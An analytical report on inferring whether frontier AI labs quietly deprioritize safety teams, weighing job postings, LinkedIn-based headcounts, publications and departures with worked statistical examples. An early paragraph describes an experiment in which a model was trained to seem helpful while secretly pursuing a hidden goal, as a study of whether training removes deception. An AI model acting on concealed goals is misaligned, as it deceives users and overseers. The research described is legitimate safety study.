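# Inferring quiet deprioritization of lab safety teams from hiring, publications and departures

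## What quiet deprioritization is, and why outsiders must infer it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety teams are the staff whose main job is to study, measure or reduce harm from those models. Some former employees complain that the companies put products ahead of this work, and the companies reply that safety is a priority. Almost nobody outside can check, because the labs rarely publish how many people or how much computing power their safety work receives. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence such as job postings, professional profiles, research papers, resignations and leaks to the press. It is still unclear how reliably any of this evidence shows neglect or investment.

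### What a safety team does and what it can lose

Some safety work is research that does little for this year's customers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a 2023 meeting of Anthropic's alignment team, which tries to make models do what people actually ask of them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was working on a version of Claude, the company's model, that would appear to give helpful answers while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to learn whether a standard training method would remove the deception. Other safety staff work much closer to the product, testing new models for dangerous abilities or running classifiers that monitor for misuse.

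Any count of safety staff depends on what counts as safety work. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey of papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI up to July 2024, counted only work to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson used a broader definition in March 2026. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, includes people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Anthropic objected that even this count missed many people, because safety ran through all its key teams and was "not siloed into one function". The objection has some force. An engineer who spends a fifth of her week on safeguards does safety work even though it is not her main job, and a company that spread its safety specialists among product groups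 could look from outside as if it had lost them.

A safety team needs staff, compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips) and authority over releases, and a company can cut any one of these without cutting the others. Safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* noted in its account of Anthropic's draft share prospectus. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides one stock of compute among safety research, customers and capability research (work that makes models more powerful). Any compute added for safety experiments has to come from one of the other two uses. A lab that runs short of chips for its customers may therefore cut its safety experiments even if no one there has changed their mind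 about safety.

A safety team's authority, meaning its power to delay, change or stop a release, is harder to see, and the team can lose it while keeping every employee and every chip. Former staff told Olson that they had rarely seen a company hold a model back over safety concerns. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast script from a careers organisation that treats AI as a leading risk, reports that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The script also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding how good Astra was at hacking. Somebody at OpenAI evidently could stop work on safety grounds, but an outsider cannot tell whether that was the safety staff or the chief executive.

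### Deprioritization, loud and quiet

Deprioritization is a fall in the staff, compute or authority that a company gives to safety work, in absolute terms or relative to the company's other work. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a company that hires quickly in sales and engineering but slowly in safety deprioritizes safety in relative terms.

Deprioritization is quiet when the company doesn't announce it, or announces it as a routine change. Labs have reasons to prefer this, because they recruit and compete partly on their reputation for care, and public promises, such as OpenAI's in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, make an open retreat embarrassing. Quiet deprioritization is hard to identify mainly because an announcement that sounds routine may also describe a routine change.

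When OpenAI reorganized in July 2026, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described the change as the latest of many safety exits and team closures. It is natural to read the merger as a demotion for safety, since an executive who also answers for research progress has a motive to compromise on safety. The merger can also be read as a promotion, since someone who runs research can change how the company builds a model, while a separate head of safety may only get to object at the end. The organization chart is compatible with both readings, so an outsider would need to know how the company handled the next conflict between a safety concern and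 a launch date to choose between them.

Sometimes what happened is in dispute too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, and had moved senior members into other teams. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders in each risk area reported to the head of safety. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement.

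### Level and share

Much of the argument about whether a lab has neglected safety arises because some people measure the level of a safety resource and others measure its share. The level is the absolute amount, such as the number of staff or chip-hours. The share is that amount divided by the company's total.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety. Two years later it has 3,000 employees, 150 of whom work on safety. The number of safety staff has risen by half, but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10% to 5%. Of the 2,000 people the company added, only 50 went to safety. That is 2.5%, a smaller share than in the whole workforce at either date.

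A spokesperson can say that investment in safety grew by 50%, and a critic can say that the company deprioritized safety, without either of them lying. OpenAI told Olson that it had large and growing safety teams, which is compatible with the count in her column of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs, a little over 3%.

Which measure matters more depends on the work. A good method for detecting deception in a model serves a company of 3,000 as well as a company of 1,000, so for this kind of research the team's absolute size is reasonable to watch. The work of testing and monitoring grows with the number of models and products, so a team of fixed size falls behind as the company expands.

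Gan's model gives a further reason to care about safety's share of compute, even for research. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later danger, while capability research determines when new and riskier abilities arrive. Moving compute from capability research to safety research therefore supports more safety work and leaves more time for knowledge to build up before each ability arrives. Conversely, a lab could raise its safety compute every year and still reach a given ability with less safety knowledge, because capability research grew faster. Gan's results come from a calibrated simulation and describe no actual company, but this argument needs few assumptions beyond the idea that safety knowledge takes time to build.

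A share also needs a denominator, and the choice can change the result considerably. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs publish audited breakdowns of their compute, and gives an illustrative one. In it, capability research takes 64% of all compute, and research that does little to advance capabilities, which includes safety research, takes 4%. That 4% is about 6% of research compute. If the lab then doubled the compute it used to serve customers and changed nothing else, the share of all compute would fall and the share of research compute would stay the same. Someone using the share of all compute could then report a decline for safety even though safety research had lost no compute.

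A small share of compute does not prove neglect either. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A change in the share over time, measured with the same definition and denominator, is better evidence than a low figure on one date.

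### When the total holds steady and the work changes

A lab's safety staff and compute can both hold steady, in absolute terms and as a share of the lab's total, while the work they support changes. Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown gives 4% of compute to safety research and another 4% to safeguard classifiers, which monitor current products for misuse. An observer who counts both as safety gets 8%. If the company moved three points from research to classifiers, the total would still be 8%, but safety research would have lost three quarters of its compute.

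People will disagree about what to call this. By the definition given earlier, the company has deprioritized long-term research, the kind Hubinger was doing, but not safety work as a whole. Someone who worries mainly about future models would say the long-term research mattered most. The company could answer that classifiers prevent harm its present models would otherwise do. I don't expect outside data to settle that argument, but it can show that the shift took place if whoever does the counting separates the kinds of work.

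Safety work and capability work are hard to separate at the edges. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a workable definition of capability work and concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect one. They preferred to label some harmless work as capability work rather than let capability work pass as something else. That suits their purpose of limiting capability research, but their definition would be a poor measure of a company's safety effort because it counts doubtful cases as capability work.

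### What outsiders have instead

Companies seldom publish any of these quantities. The four labs in Olson's column gave her no staff figures. Anthropic's share prospectus, which securities regulators require, puts total headcount at about 5,300, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but The Indian Express found no figure in the draft for spending on safety research. Anthropic made a rare exception in September 2026, when it disclosed that safety work had taken about 6% of its AI research compute in one sample week. Soni reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, along with the company's rule that work counted as capability work if it served safety and capabilities equally.

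That leaves five signals that an outsider can collect:

- Job postings could reveal the staff a company wants to add, and for which kinds of safety work.
- Professional profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, could reveal the number of safety staff and their share of the workforce.
- Papers and blog posts could reveal what research staff are working on and, less directly, how much compute they have.
- Departures could reveal a loss of staff, and the reasons people give on leaving could reveal a loss of compute or authority.
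- Press reports based on leaks could reveal a cut in any of the three, including the loss of authority when a company merges or dissolves a team.

All of these are indirect evidence of the resource itself. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of the labs' research output, opens by warning that it measures its variable accurately but that the variable's connection to the thing of interest is dubious. The weakness of departure statements is their lack of detail. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "take[n] a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). He was in a position to know, but the phrase is about priority in general and doesn't show how many staff or chips the team had.

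### How much one signal should count

The likelihood ratio gives a way to state how much a signal is worth. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the company has cut safety work, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company has not. An observer starts with some prior opinion, expressed as odds (the probability that the company has made a cut, divided by the probability that it has not), and multiplies:

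posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has cut its safety work, which gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The observer then sees a signal that is three times as likely after a cut as without one. The new odds are 0.75, a probability of about 43%. These numbers are also invented, but counting labs shows how they work. Suppose 20 out of 100 labs have made cuts, and the signal appears at 60% of those 20 and at 20% of the other 80. It appears at 12 labs that made cuts and 16 that did not, and 12 out of 28 is 43%. A signal that triples the odds is fairly good, but the observer should still think it more likely than not that the lab has made no cuts.

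The absence of the signal is also evidence. In the same group, the signal is missing at 8 labs that made cuts and 64 that did not, so an observer who looked for it and found nothing should lower their estimate of the chance that a lab made cuts from 20% to about 11%. This only works for someone who looked. A newspaper reader who hears about signals when they appear, but never about searches that found nothing, will grow more suspicious whatever the labs do.

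If a signal is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing, however dramatic the signal is. I think the example at the end of Olson's column comes close to this. She argues that having to crawl LinkedIn for numbers the labs could have provided suggests that safety may not be the priority they claim. But she also notes that AI firms have long been secretive about their work, including how they build their models and what data they use. A lab with that habit would probably withhold its safety headcount whether the number was rising or falling. A company with a flattering figure has some reason to publish it, which can justify a ratio above 1, but only slightly.

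The ratio also depends on which kind of cut the observer has in mind. OpenAI's statement that its safety teams were large and growing is decent evidence against a fall in the number of safety staff, if one thinks the company would avoid a false claim that its own employees could expose. It is almost no evidence about safety's share of staff, because the invented company that went from 100 safety staff out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000 could truthfully have said the same thing, and so could a company that had kept its share at 10%.

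## What job postings show about safety hiring

A lab usually has to advertise its jobs, so its careers page is one of the few places where it regularly publishes information about its staffing. Each posting gives a job title, a description of the work and often the team's name. An outsider who checks the page often enough can estimate how much of the lab's hiring is for safety. Estimating how many people work on safety requires several more assumptions, some of them shaky.

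### How to build the count

The first step is to save a copy of the careers page at regular intervals, because companies take postings down once they fill the job. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) used a US government survey of about 16,000 workplaces a month to estimate that vacancies in the information industry stayed open for 32 working days on average. If jobs fill at a constant daily rate, as the paper's model assumes, someone who saves the page once a quarter will miss about six in ten of those vacancies, while someone who saves it every week will miss fewer than one in ten.

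A lab may list one job separately in San Francisco and London, or take a posting down and put it up again with a new date. Counting these duplicates consistently matters more than whether each job counts once or twice, because otherwise a change in how the lab lists jobs will look like a change in hiring.

Sorting the postings into safety and everything else is harder. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* when measuring how much ordinary companies invest in AI. They scored about 15,000 skills that appear in job postings rather than trust a hand-written list of AI keywords. Each skill's score was the share of postings requiring it that also mentioned AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, scored 0.9 and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. A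 posting's score was the average over its required skills, and anything above 0.1 counted as an AI job.

This method would be harder to apply to safety, even starting from terms like "interpretability" or "red-teaming". Babina and colleagues had 180 million postings to learn from, while a lab has a few hundred open at a time, and safety and capability researchers need many of the same skills. A person probably has to read each posting and decide whether it is a safety role. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a count of openings at AI safety organisations, takes roles straight from employers' hiring systems, which avoids the bias of a hand-picked job board. It still keeps Anthropic separate, because most of Anthropic's roles are not safety work.

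The last step is a division, repeated for every date:

safety share of openings = open safety roles ÷ all open roles

This share of hiring can differ a lot from the share of staff. Babina and colleagues found that AI jobs made up about 0.8% of postings at US public companies in 2018 but only 0.29% of employees. Differences between the two datasets may explain some of that gap, but a growing specialism will generally have a larger share of postings than of the workforce.

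### What Epoch AI found in March 2026

The most careful published count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed open roles collected in early March 2026 from the leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Their main finding was a sharp rise in go-to-market roles (sales and related jobs), much of it in technical jobs helping customers adopt AI.

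| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of go-to-market: helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

The same comparison would mean little for Google DeepMind, because Google's existing sales force sells the Gemini models. Likewise, if another part of the parent company does some of the safety work, DeepMind's own postings will not show it.

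Denain and Hutcheson give no figure for safety, and they don't explain how they sorted roles into categories or where they got the year-earlier figures. Safety researchers presumably fall under research, but engineers who build misuse classifiers could be anywhere in the 57% of Anthropic's openings, or the 65% of OpenAI's, that are neither research nor go-to-market. The safety share could therefore be larger or smaller than the research share. The study does support the conclusions that research of every kind made up a small part of both companies' openings and that sales openings had grown faster than the rest.

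Safety's share of a lab's job postings can fall without any cut in safety hiring, because growth in other areas also lowers it. Consider a hypothetical lab with 500 open roles, of which 85 (17%) are in sales and 40 (8%) are in safety. If it advertises 101 more sales jobs and changes nothing else, sales rises to 31% of 601 openings and safety falls to 6.7%, though the lab still has 40 safety openings. The growth of go-to-market postings would by itself have cut the average share of all other categories by about a sixth at Anthropic and about an eighth at OpenAI.

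One remedy is to leave sales roles out of the denominator. The hypothetical lab then has 40 safety roles out of 415 both times, or 9.6%. This seems fairer for long-term research, but less suitable for misuse monitoring, because that work grows with sales. The number of safety openings is worth reporting alongside either percentage.

The number of safety research openings is likely to be small. Denain and Hutcheson report that OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its listed roles, which implies 600 to 840 openings in total and perhaps 40 to 60 in research. Safety would account for some of those research openings.

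Other counts differ from Epoch's, partly because they define the categories differently. getchime.co's *Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring GTM roles*, a software vendor's blog post, puts sales at about 20% of openings at both companies. Removing customer-adoption roles from Epoch's figures also gives 20% for Anthropic, but 11% for OpenAI, so a narrower definition can't explain the whole gap. The two counts may also come from different months.

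Only one of the sources here reports a trend in safety postings at named labs. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, apparently from early 2025, mentions fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but gives no numbers. The organisation lists only jobs it thinks can help reduce the largest risks, and it admits that these judgements are difficult and sometimes wrong. It also says it had become better at finding jobs, and its monthly average of AI roles rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024. Better coverage should have raised OpenAI's count, so the fall is slightly stronger evidence of a real decline in safety postings than it would be if coverage had stayed the same. However, the fall could also reflect a stricter view of which OpenAI jobs were worth listing.

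### From a posting to a person

A job posting shows only that a lab wants to hire. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

Some employers post jobs they don't intend to fill. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, estimated that up to 21% of job postings may be "ghost jobs", with no vacancy behind them now or in the near future. He had a language model label interview reviews from the employer-review site Glassdoor, trained a second model on those labels, and applied it to about 269,000 reviews. Nobody checked the results against what the employers actually did, and one of his examples, an interview with no questions about competence, could just be a bad interview. The estimate is uncertain, but Ng found that ghost jobs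 were more common in specialised fields and larger firms, and his definition includes postings that a company keeps up to maintain a supply of candidates. A permanent listing for alignment researchers could easily be one of those, even if the lab would hire an excellent applicant right away.

Ghost postings distort a trend only if their rate changes, because a steady rate inflates every count by the same proportion. The rate may have changed. Ng cites an estimate from the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024. If a lab followed that pattern and made one hire from each successful posting, it could have doubled its safety postings over those years while hiring only a quarter more people through them.

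Plenty of hiring also happens without a posting. Davis and colleagues found that 42% of hires took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month, though many of those jobs opened and closed within the month. An earlier working paper, *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), estimated that more than one hire in six involved no vacancy at all. Employers recruit through personal networks, take on a good candidate who is available, or convert temporary staff into permanent ones. A lab does something similar to the last of these when it offers a research fellow a job at the end of a fellowship. The careers page won't show that hire, nor will it show engineers who transfer between product and safety teams. Senior hires are especially easy to miss because, according to 80,000 Hours, employers often don't advertise such roles publicly.

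Some safety roles can't be identified from their job titles. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's reading of the labs' careers pages, describes Anthropic's Safeguards team as machine-learning engineers who build safety into the product. A search for "safety" in job titles could miss these engineers and could also include fire safety staff.

A less obvious bias works in the other direction and can make safety's share of openings larger than its share of new staff. Davis and colleagues found that workplaces with stable employment filled 1% to 2% of their vacancies per day, while those growing by 7% or more in a month filled over 10%. If the same holds between departments of one company, a fast-growing sales team will fill its openings quickly while safety openings stay listed.

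### How well postings track investment

Despite these faults, postings carry information about companies in general. In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019) found that companies whose postings increased tended to perform better afterwards. According to a passage from their paper quoted in LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data*, a rise in postings was also associated with growth in the number of employees a year later.

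Babina and colleagues come closer to the problem of measuring one specialism. They compared each company's share of AI postings with its share of AI employees, taken from a separate database of résumés. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put companies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, rose from 0.27 in 2010 to 0.48 in 2018. With industry, company size and local conditions held constant, it fell from 0.65 to 0.50. They concluded that postings are a good proxy when data on actual employees is unavailable, but they preferred résumés for their own main results because unfilled vacancies exaggerate investment and postings miss people who join through acquisitions.

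The comparison is decent evidence that companies with more AI postings tend to have more AI staff in the same year. It doesn't show whether a fall in one company's postings means a fall in its staff, which is what someone watching a lab wants to know. Even across companies, a correlation of 0.5 means that one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

Job counts for a small team also vary a lot by chance. Suppose a safety team of a few dozen people averages ten openings at a time, and jobs open and fill independently of each other. If an observer compares two days several months apart, the second count will be lower by four or more about one time in five. The observer could then report a 40% fall in safety hiring when the lab's plans had not changed. Averaging over many months helps, but it also makes a real cut take longer to detect.

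A lack of postings is even weaker evidence. The newsletter reports only seven research postings at OpenAI across ten named research teams, so at least three teams probably had none. A team with no openings may be fully staffed or about to close. Suppose that a team facing cuts has no openings 90% of the time, and a healthy small team has none 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise an observer's estimate of the chance that the team faces cuts from 20% to about 27%. The 90% and 60% are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible values that make the ratio large.

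Job postings are better evidence that a lab has started something than that it has stopped. Denain and Hutcheson think postings are most informative when they reveal new bets, and they inferred from 15 openings that OpenAI was working on a portable device, probably with a camera. Similarly, several detailed postings for a previously unknown safety team would be fairly good evidence of a new investment.

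### One posting, two readings

Even a prominent safety posting may only be meant to replace someone who left. Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers class 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit. A wave of resignations from a safety team could therefore increase its postings, which an observer could mistake for expansion. Gutierrez and colleagues found that postings predicted performance better when they probably reflected growth rather than replacement.

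On 27 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was looking for a head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported the salary as $555,000 a year plus equity. The job was to lead OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to track model abilities that could create severe new risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

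MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI* described the job as a "new role", but eWeek's *Sam Altman* noted that Aleksander Madry had held it before. If the role was new, OpenAI was adding a senior safety post. If it wasn't, OpenAI was filling a gap, and the posting showed mainly that an important safety job had no permanent holder. A count of open roles goes up by one in both cases. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know when the last holder left and who had done the work since. The salary suggests that OpenAI seriously wanted to fill the post, but it doesn't show how much staff or compute came with it.

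This posting advertised a real job. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that it had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, previously listed as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Mercan and Schoefer describe how such moves create chains, in which each person who quits leaves a vacancy for someone else to fill. If Anthropic then advertised for a successor, the two labs would have published two safety postings but gained at most one person between them. The appointment didn't secure the team's standing either. Six months later, OpenAI was denying a report that it had dissolved the Preparedness team.

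## Counting safety staff from professional profiles

Professional profiles, most of them on LinkedIn, can bring an outsider closer to the real number of safety staff than job postings can, because they describe people who already work at a lab. They usually give a job title and start date, and sometimes a team name. It is still hard to decide which of a lab's thousands of employees work on safety. Two published counts for Anthropic, less than a year apart, differ by a factor of three.

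### How to build the count

The observer starts with a list of everyone who names the lab as their current employer. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, built such lists for 403 consulting firms to find out how many of their staff could do machine-learning research. LinkedIn's recruiting tool gave them current information but allowed only simple filters and keyword searches. A commercial copy of LinkedIn's data let them run language models over whole résumés, but it was sometimes out of date, and they had to leave out companies with more than 50,000 employees. That limit would be a problem for counting Google DeepMind's staff, since some may list their employer only as Google.

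The next step is to decide whether each person counts as safety staff. Job title and stated team are enough in the easy cases. When Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) used his LinkedIn profile to describe him as an AI safety lead who had worked on product launches and speculative long-term systems. Almost any rule would count him, but a rule that separated near-term from long-term work would have to divide him between the two categories.

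For less obvious cases, Schons and colleagues had two people independently read 585 résumés and mark each one yes or no. They then looked for words that distinguished the two groups, discarding misleading ones such as company and city names. They tested keyword filters and language-model prompts against the readers' answers. A safety count needs the same care, because a salesperson who describes Anthropic as an AI safety company would match a search for "AI safety".

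Papers, blog posts and staff pages can help identify safety staff whose profiles are missing or uninformative. The observer has to check that each author currently works at the lab, since papers also list university collaborators and former employees. This step favours people who publish, so an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what happens inside a model) is easier to find than an engineer who keeps a misuse monitor running.

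The last step is to divide the number of identified safety staff by the number of all staff. Both numbers should come from the same source if possible. If a fifth of a lab's employees have no profile, dividing a LinkedIn count of safety staff by the official headcount gives a share that is a fifth too low. Dividing by the LinkedIn total removes the error, provided safety staff are as likely as their colleagues to have a profile. Official or estimated totals are still useful as a check, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database of them.

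### Olson's estimate of March 2026

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. She called the count a "rough estimate". It came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that, according to the full text in Mint, crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

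Glass.ai describes its system as fully automated in *How our AI research capability works*. Automation makes it practical to read that many pages, but it also makes the error rate important, and Olson's column doesn't report it.

The firm counted broadly, including people with generic titles, "fellows" on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Olson describes the 373 as working full time on safety, which seems inconsistent with including bug bounty participants, who are usually not employees. Counting them among the safety staff but not among the 11,000 employees would make the share too high. However, Olson accepts that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the estimates were too low.

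Her column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 safety staff. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026), an extract from a column six weeks earlier, gives the company's total headcount, so about 6% of its employees worked on safety. The other three labs had the remaining 254 safety staff. If Glass.ai used a similar total for Anthropic, those three labs together had more than 9,000 employees, of whom at most about 2.8% worked on safety. The share could vary widely among the three.

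Olson's broad claim that safety staff are a small minority at these companies would hold even if her estimate were far off. If Glass.ai had missed half of them, the true share would still be under 7%. But her estimate is very weak evidence of deprioritization because there is no earlier count to compare it with, and the share could have risen from 2% to 3.4% or fallen to it from 6%.

The share could also have changed soon afterwards. That same month, Evans (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, across every function. OpenAI would need 78% more safety staff to keep their share constant. If the 5,300 employees in Anthropic's later share prospectus include the same kinds of employee as the earlier 2,000, Anthropic would need about 315 safety staff on Glass.ai's definition to stay at 6%.

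### A narrower count from 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that estimates the size of the whole AI safety field, gives much lower numbers for the labs: 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. A separate list of non-technical work adds ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and none at Anthropic.

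The author explained the method in reply to readers' questions. For each organisation, they looked at its team page, LinkedIn, its research and the people associated with that research, then made "an intuitive guess". For the large labs, they also used research agendas, and included teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability.

One reader was surprised that the estimates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The author agreed that the estimates could be too low, since both companies had been growing fast, and added that the method could miss many staff who sometimes work on safety.

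Another reader noticed that the author had raised the post's figures for past years, and suggested that the current total for the field might also need to rise by 50% to 100%. The author replied that some of the revision came from adding organisations and from a change in the model. If the reader's correction applied to Anthropic, the company would have had 60 to 80 technical safety staff, well short of 119. Growth between the two counts may explain part of the remaining gap, but the definitions also differ, since Glass.ai included security work, fellows and bug bounty participants. A chart that plotted 40 and 119 together would show a close to meaningless tripling of Anthropic's safety staff in a few months.

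The post's history of the field can't show cuts at a single lab either, because its model assumes that every organisation has had its current number of safety staff since its founding. The model gives DeepMind 30 in every year from 2010, which the author conceded was probably too high for the early years. It gives OpenAI 15 in every year from 2016, including 2024, when a former researcher said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

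### One lab, counted three ways

The definition used for safety staff can reverse a trend as well as change a total. The table below counts the staff of an invented lab twice, a year apart. Trust-and-safety staff enforce the rules on how customers use a product, for example by reviewing accounts that other users have reported.

| Who counts as safety staff | First count (2,000 employees) | Second count (3,000 employees) | Change in number |
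|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 30 (1.5%) | 24 (0.8%) | down 20% |
| Plus misuse safeguards and evaluation | 100 (5%) | 150 (5%) | up 50% |
| Plus policy and trust-and-safety | 200 (10%) | 330 (11%) | up 65% |

The trend depends on how safety staff are defined, even with everyone classified correctly. Under the narrow definition, the lab has cut both the number of safety staff and their share of its workforce. Under the middle definition, safety staff have grown at the same rate as the company, and under the broad one they have grown faster.

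The 2025 post is closest to the first row. Glass.ai's broader count is harder to place, but it clearly belongs further down. Publishing the rows separately would let readers apply their own definition. The first row matters most to someone worried about long-term research, but it has the smallest count, so a few mistakes can change it a lot.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

Schons and colleagues, unusually, measured how often their method was wrong. Their final classifier had a sensitivity of 0.79, meaning that it found 79% of the people whom human reviewers had marked as capable researchers. Its specificity was 0.926, so it wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. It was therefore between 10 and 11 times as likely to accept a capable researcher as anyone else. That is a high likelihood ratio for judging one person, but the resulting count can still be far off when most people on the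 list aren't capable researchers.

Suppose a classifier for safety staff had the same error rates, and a lab had 2,000 employees, 100 of them in safety. The classifier would correctly identify 79 of the 100 and wrongly add about 141 of the other 1,900. It would count about 220 safety staff, more than twice the true number, and nearly two thirds of them would not work in safety.

If the lab then doubled to 4,000 employees without hiring anyone for safety, the classifier would still find 79 safety staff but would wrongly add about 289 others, for a total of 368. An observer would report nearly 150 new safety staff when there were none. Safety's measured share would fall only from 11% to 9%, while its true share would halve from 5% to 2.5%. False positives can therefore hide a relative decline in safety staffing at a fast-growing company.

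There is a standard correction, which subtracts the false positives one would expect:

estimated safety staff = (number flagged − 0.074 × all staff) ÷ (0.79 − 0.074)

This gives 100 at both dates, but it needs an accurate error rate. If the observer flagged 220 people at the first date but believed the false-positive rate was 6% instead of 7.4%, the corrected estimate would be 137. For a single lab, it's probably better to have a person read all 220 flagged profiles. That would remove most of the false positives, but it wouldn't find the 21 people the classifier missed.

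The same paper shows how the method can fail outside the setting it came from. When Schons and colleagues tried it on Anthropic, they got an estimate of 9 machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, with a range of 1 to 26, which they called implausibly low. They had no language-model readings of the Anthropic résumés, so the estimate relied on keywords, and it started from an assumption about how common researchers are at consulting firms, where they are rare. With so little evidence, that assumption largely determined the result. A count of safety staff could be too low for the same reason if it starts from the assumption that they are rare.

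### What profiles leave out

Some errors come from vague job titles in the profiles. Labs give the title "member of technical staff" to many kinds of researchers and engineers, so an employee who lists only that title could be studying deception in models or training the next model. Excluding everyone with the title would miss much of the safety team, while including them all would count a large part of the company as safety staff. Papers can settle some of these cases, but only for people who publish.

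Other employees have no profile, or one that they rarely update. LinkedIn has more than 1.2 billion profiles, and Schons and colleagues cite studies in which its data matched official labour statistics fairly well, with gaps by country, age and sector. Those studies suggest the data is useful for whole industries, but they don't show how many people on a 30-person team have kept their profiles current. Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 and made his departure public only in January 2025, so a count made in between could easily have included him.

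Contractors and fellows may name the lab as their employer without appearing in its headcount. A lab that ended a fellowship programme could therefore seem to have lost safety staff even if its permanent team was unchanged. Counting temporary workers separately avoids this.

Counting people by their main job misses nearly all part-time safety work. If 50 engineers each spend a fifth of their week on safeguards, they do the work of ten full-time people, but the count includes none of them. This is the strongest version of Anthropic's complaint about the figure of 119. The count would also miss a cut if the company told those engineers to spend that time on new features instead.

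Paid non-compete periods can keep people on the list after they have stopped working. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). This assumes that people still on the payroll often leave their profiles unchanged, which is a reasonable guess.

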